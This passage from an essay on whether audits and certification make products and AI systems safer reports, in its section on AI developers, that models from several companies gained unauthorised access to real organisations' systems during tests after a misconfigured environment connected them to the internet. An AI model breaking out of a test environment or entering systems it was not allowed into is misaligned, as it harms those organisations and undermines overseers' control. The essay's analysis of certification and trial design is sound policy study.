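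According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. The Court held that certifiers had no general duty to do these things, but they had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

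So the certified process wasn't followed, and ten years of process audits missed this until records of harm to patients led to its discovery. EU rules on medical devices now require unannounced visits. An auditor of the hiring system could likewise arrive without notice and test the version that ranks real applicants, instead of one the supplier has prepared for her.

In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local subcontractor had inspected the factory. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire killed more than 250 workers. Many couldn't escape because exits were locked and windows had bars. A Pakistani court convicted two men of arson in 2020, so the inspectors could hardly have predicted how the fire would start, but they could have checked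 whether workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause.

These cases show that certification doesn't guarantee safety. They can't show how often it fails, since people study them because they ended badly. Suppose that, over ten years, two of 1,000 certified factories and six of 1,000 similar uncertified factories had deadly fires. Certification might have prevented four fires, yet a reader who knew only about the two in certified factories would think certification was worthless.

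### AI developers with certificates

Some AI developers already had certificates for their management systems when their models entered outside companies' computers in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. OpenAI had reported nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Meta (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026) and Google (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026) later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

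Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the auditing firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Such certificates usually last three years, so Anthropic's should still have been valid in July 2026. By then, Google had also announced certificates for some of its cloud and office services. It is unclear whether OpenAI and Meta held one at the time.

So at least one developer probably had a certified AI management system when its models broke into other people's computers. But the certificate's scope may not have included the activity that went wrong. For example, Google's certificates for office software need not cover how its researchers test a new model's hacking skills.

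ISO/IEC 42001 does at least address the kind of failure that occurred at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's assessment of the incidents in September, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The fault lay in a test environment run by another company, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The standard's annex includes controls on suppliers and on who is responsible for what. An assessor could have asked who checked that the environment was offline, though the standard doesn't list that question.

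Critics of certification can't conclude much more than this. Four companies had incidents, but we would also need to know how many similar tests uncertified companies ran and how often their models got out. Some companies also search for incidents more thoroughly than others. TechSpot reports that Anthropic found its first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. A company that didn't review its runs would have had no incidents to disclose. If certification made companies keep better records and read them, it could increase reported incidents while reducing actual ones.

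METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Such an investigation could establish what procedures staff were supposed to follow, whether they followed them and who could have noticed the open connection. It would provide much better evidence than a certificate of whether the process worked at Anthropic, but it couldn't show whether certified developers cause less harm than others.

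### A trial that would settle it

The closest thing to a decisive study is *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), on pollution control in Gujarat, India. Factories there had been choosing and paying their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings.

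Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Plants were assigned to the two groups at random, so the difference can't be due to better plants choosing stricter auditors. This strongly supports having a regulator assign and pay the auditors of hiring systems. The trial showed that honest audits work better than compromised ones, but it had no unaudited group, so it couldn't show whether audits work better than none.

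A trial for hiring systems would need a group without certification. A regulator could phase in the requirement by randomly choosing which suppliers must be certified in the first year and which two years later. Suppliers in the second group would still have to obey discrimination law while they waited. A third group could undergo outside audits that are published instead of certification, since a process certificate and an audit of results may have different effects.

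Researchers who don't work for the certifiers would collect the same information from every group, beginning before the first certificates:

- To learn whether suppliers follow the process, they would make unannounced visits and compare the dates of tests with the dates of updates.
- To learn whether it changes decisions, they would count the updates that each supplier delays, alters or withdraws for an ethical reason, and ask an outside panel which of these changes mattered.
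- To learn whether applicants are better off, they would send matched pairs of applications through ordinary employers, so that suppliers couldn't recognise the test, and examine what happened to real applicants.

Results for applicants should count most, because only they could show whether a supplier that found and corrected no problems had a perfect system or had not looked.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of uncertified systems penalised carers and certification halved this to 10%, researchers would need about 200 suppliers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If certification only reduced the figure to 15%, they would need about 900 per group, which may be more than the market contains. They would need fewer if they measured the size of each system's penalty, not just whether it had one.

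Frontier AI developers are too few for a trial of this kind, and their worst incidents are rare. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 was involved in an incident. Even if runs were independent, researchers would need about 1.1 million per group for an 80% chance of detecting that a new procedure had halved the rate. They would do better to assign procedures at random to projects within a company and count near misses, such as an open connection found in a test environment before any model has used it.

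For hiring systems, researchers should also measure some harms outside the certificate's criteria and keep the list secret from suppliers. Suppose the criteria cover sex and race, and the secret list includes age and time spent caring for relatives. If certified suppliers improve on all four, certification is probably making them more careful in general. If they improve only on sex and race, they are working only to meet the criteria, and buyers should treat the certificate as evidence only about the harms it covers.

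The simplest version of this study will no longer be possible in the EU from 2 December 2027, when the AI Act's rules for hiring systems will apply to every supplier, leaving no group still waiting to be covered that could serve as a comparison. Researchers could still compare suppliers before and after that date, or compare the EU with countries that have no such rules. To measure suppliers' conduct before the rules apply, they would need to start sending out test applications within the next twelve months.
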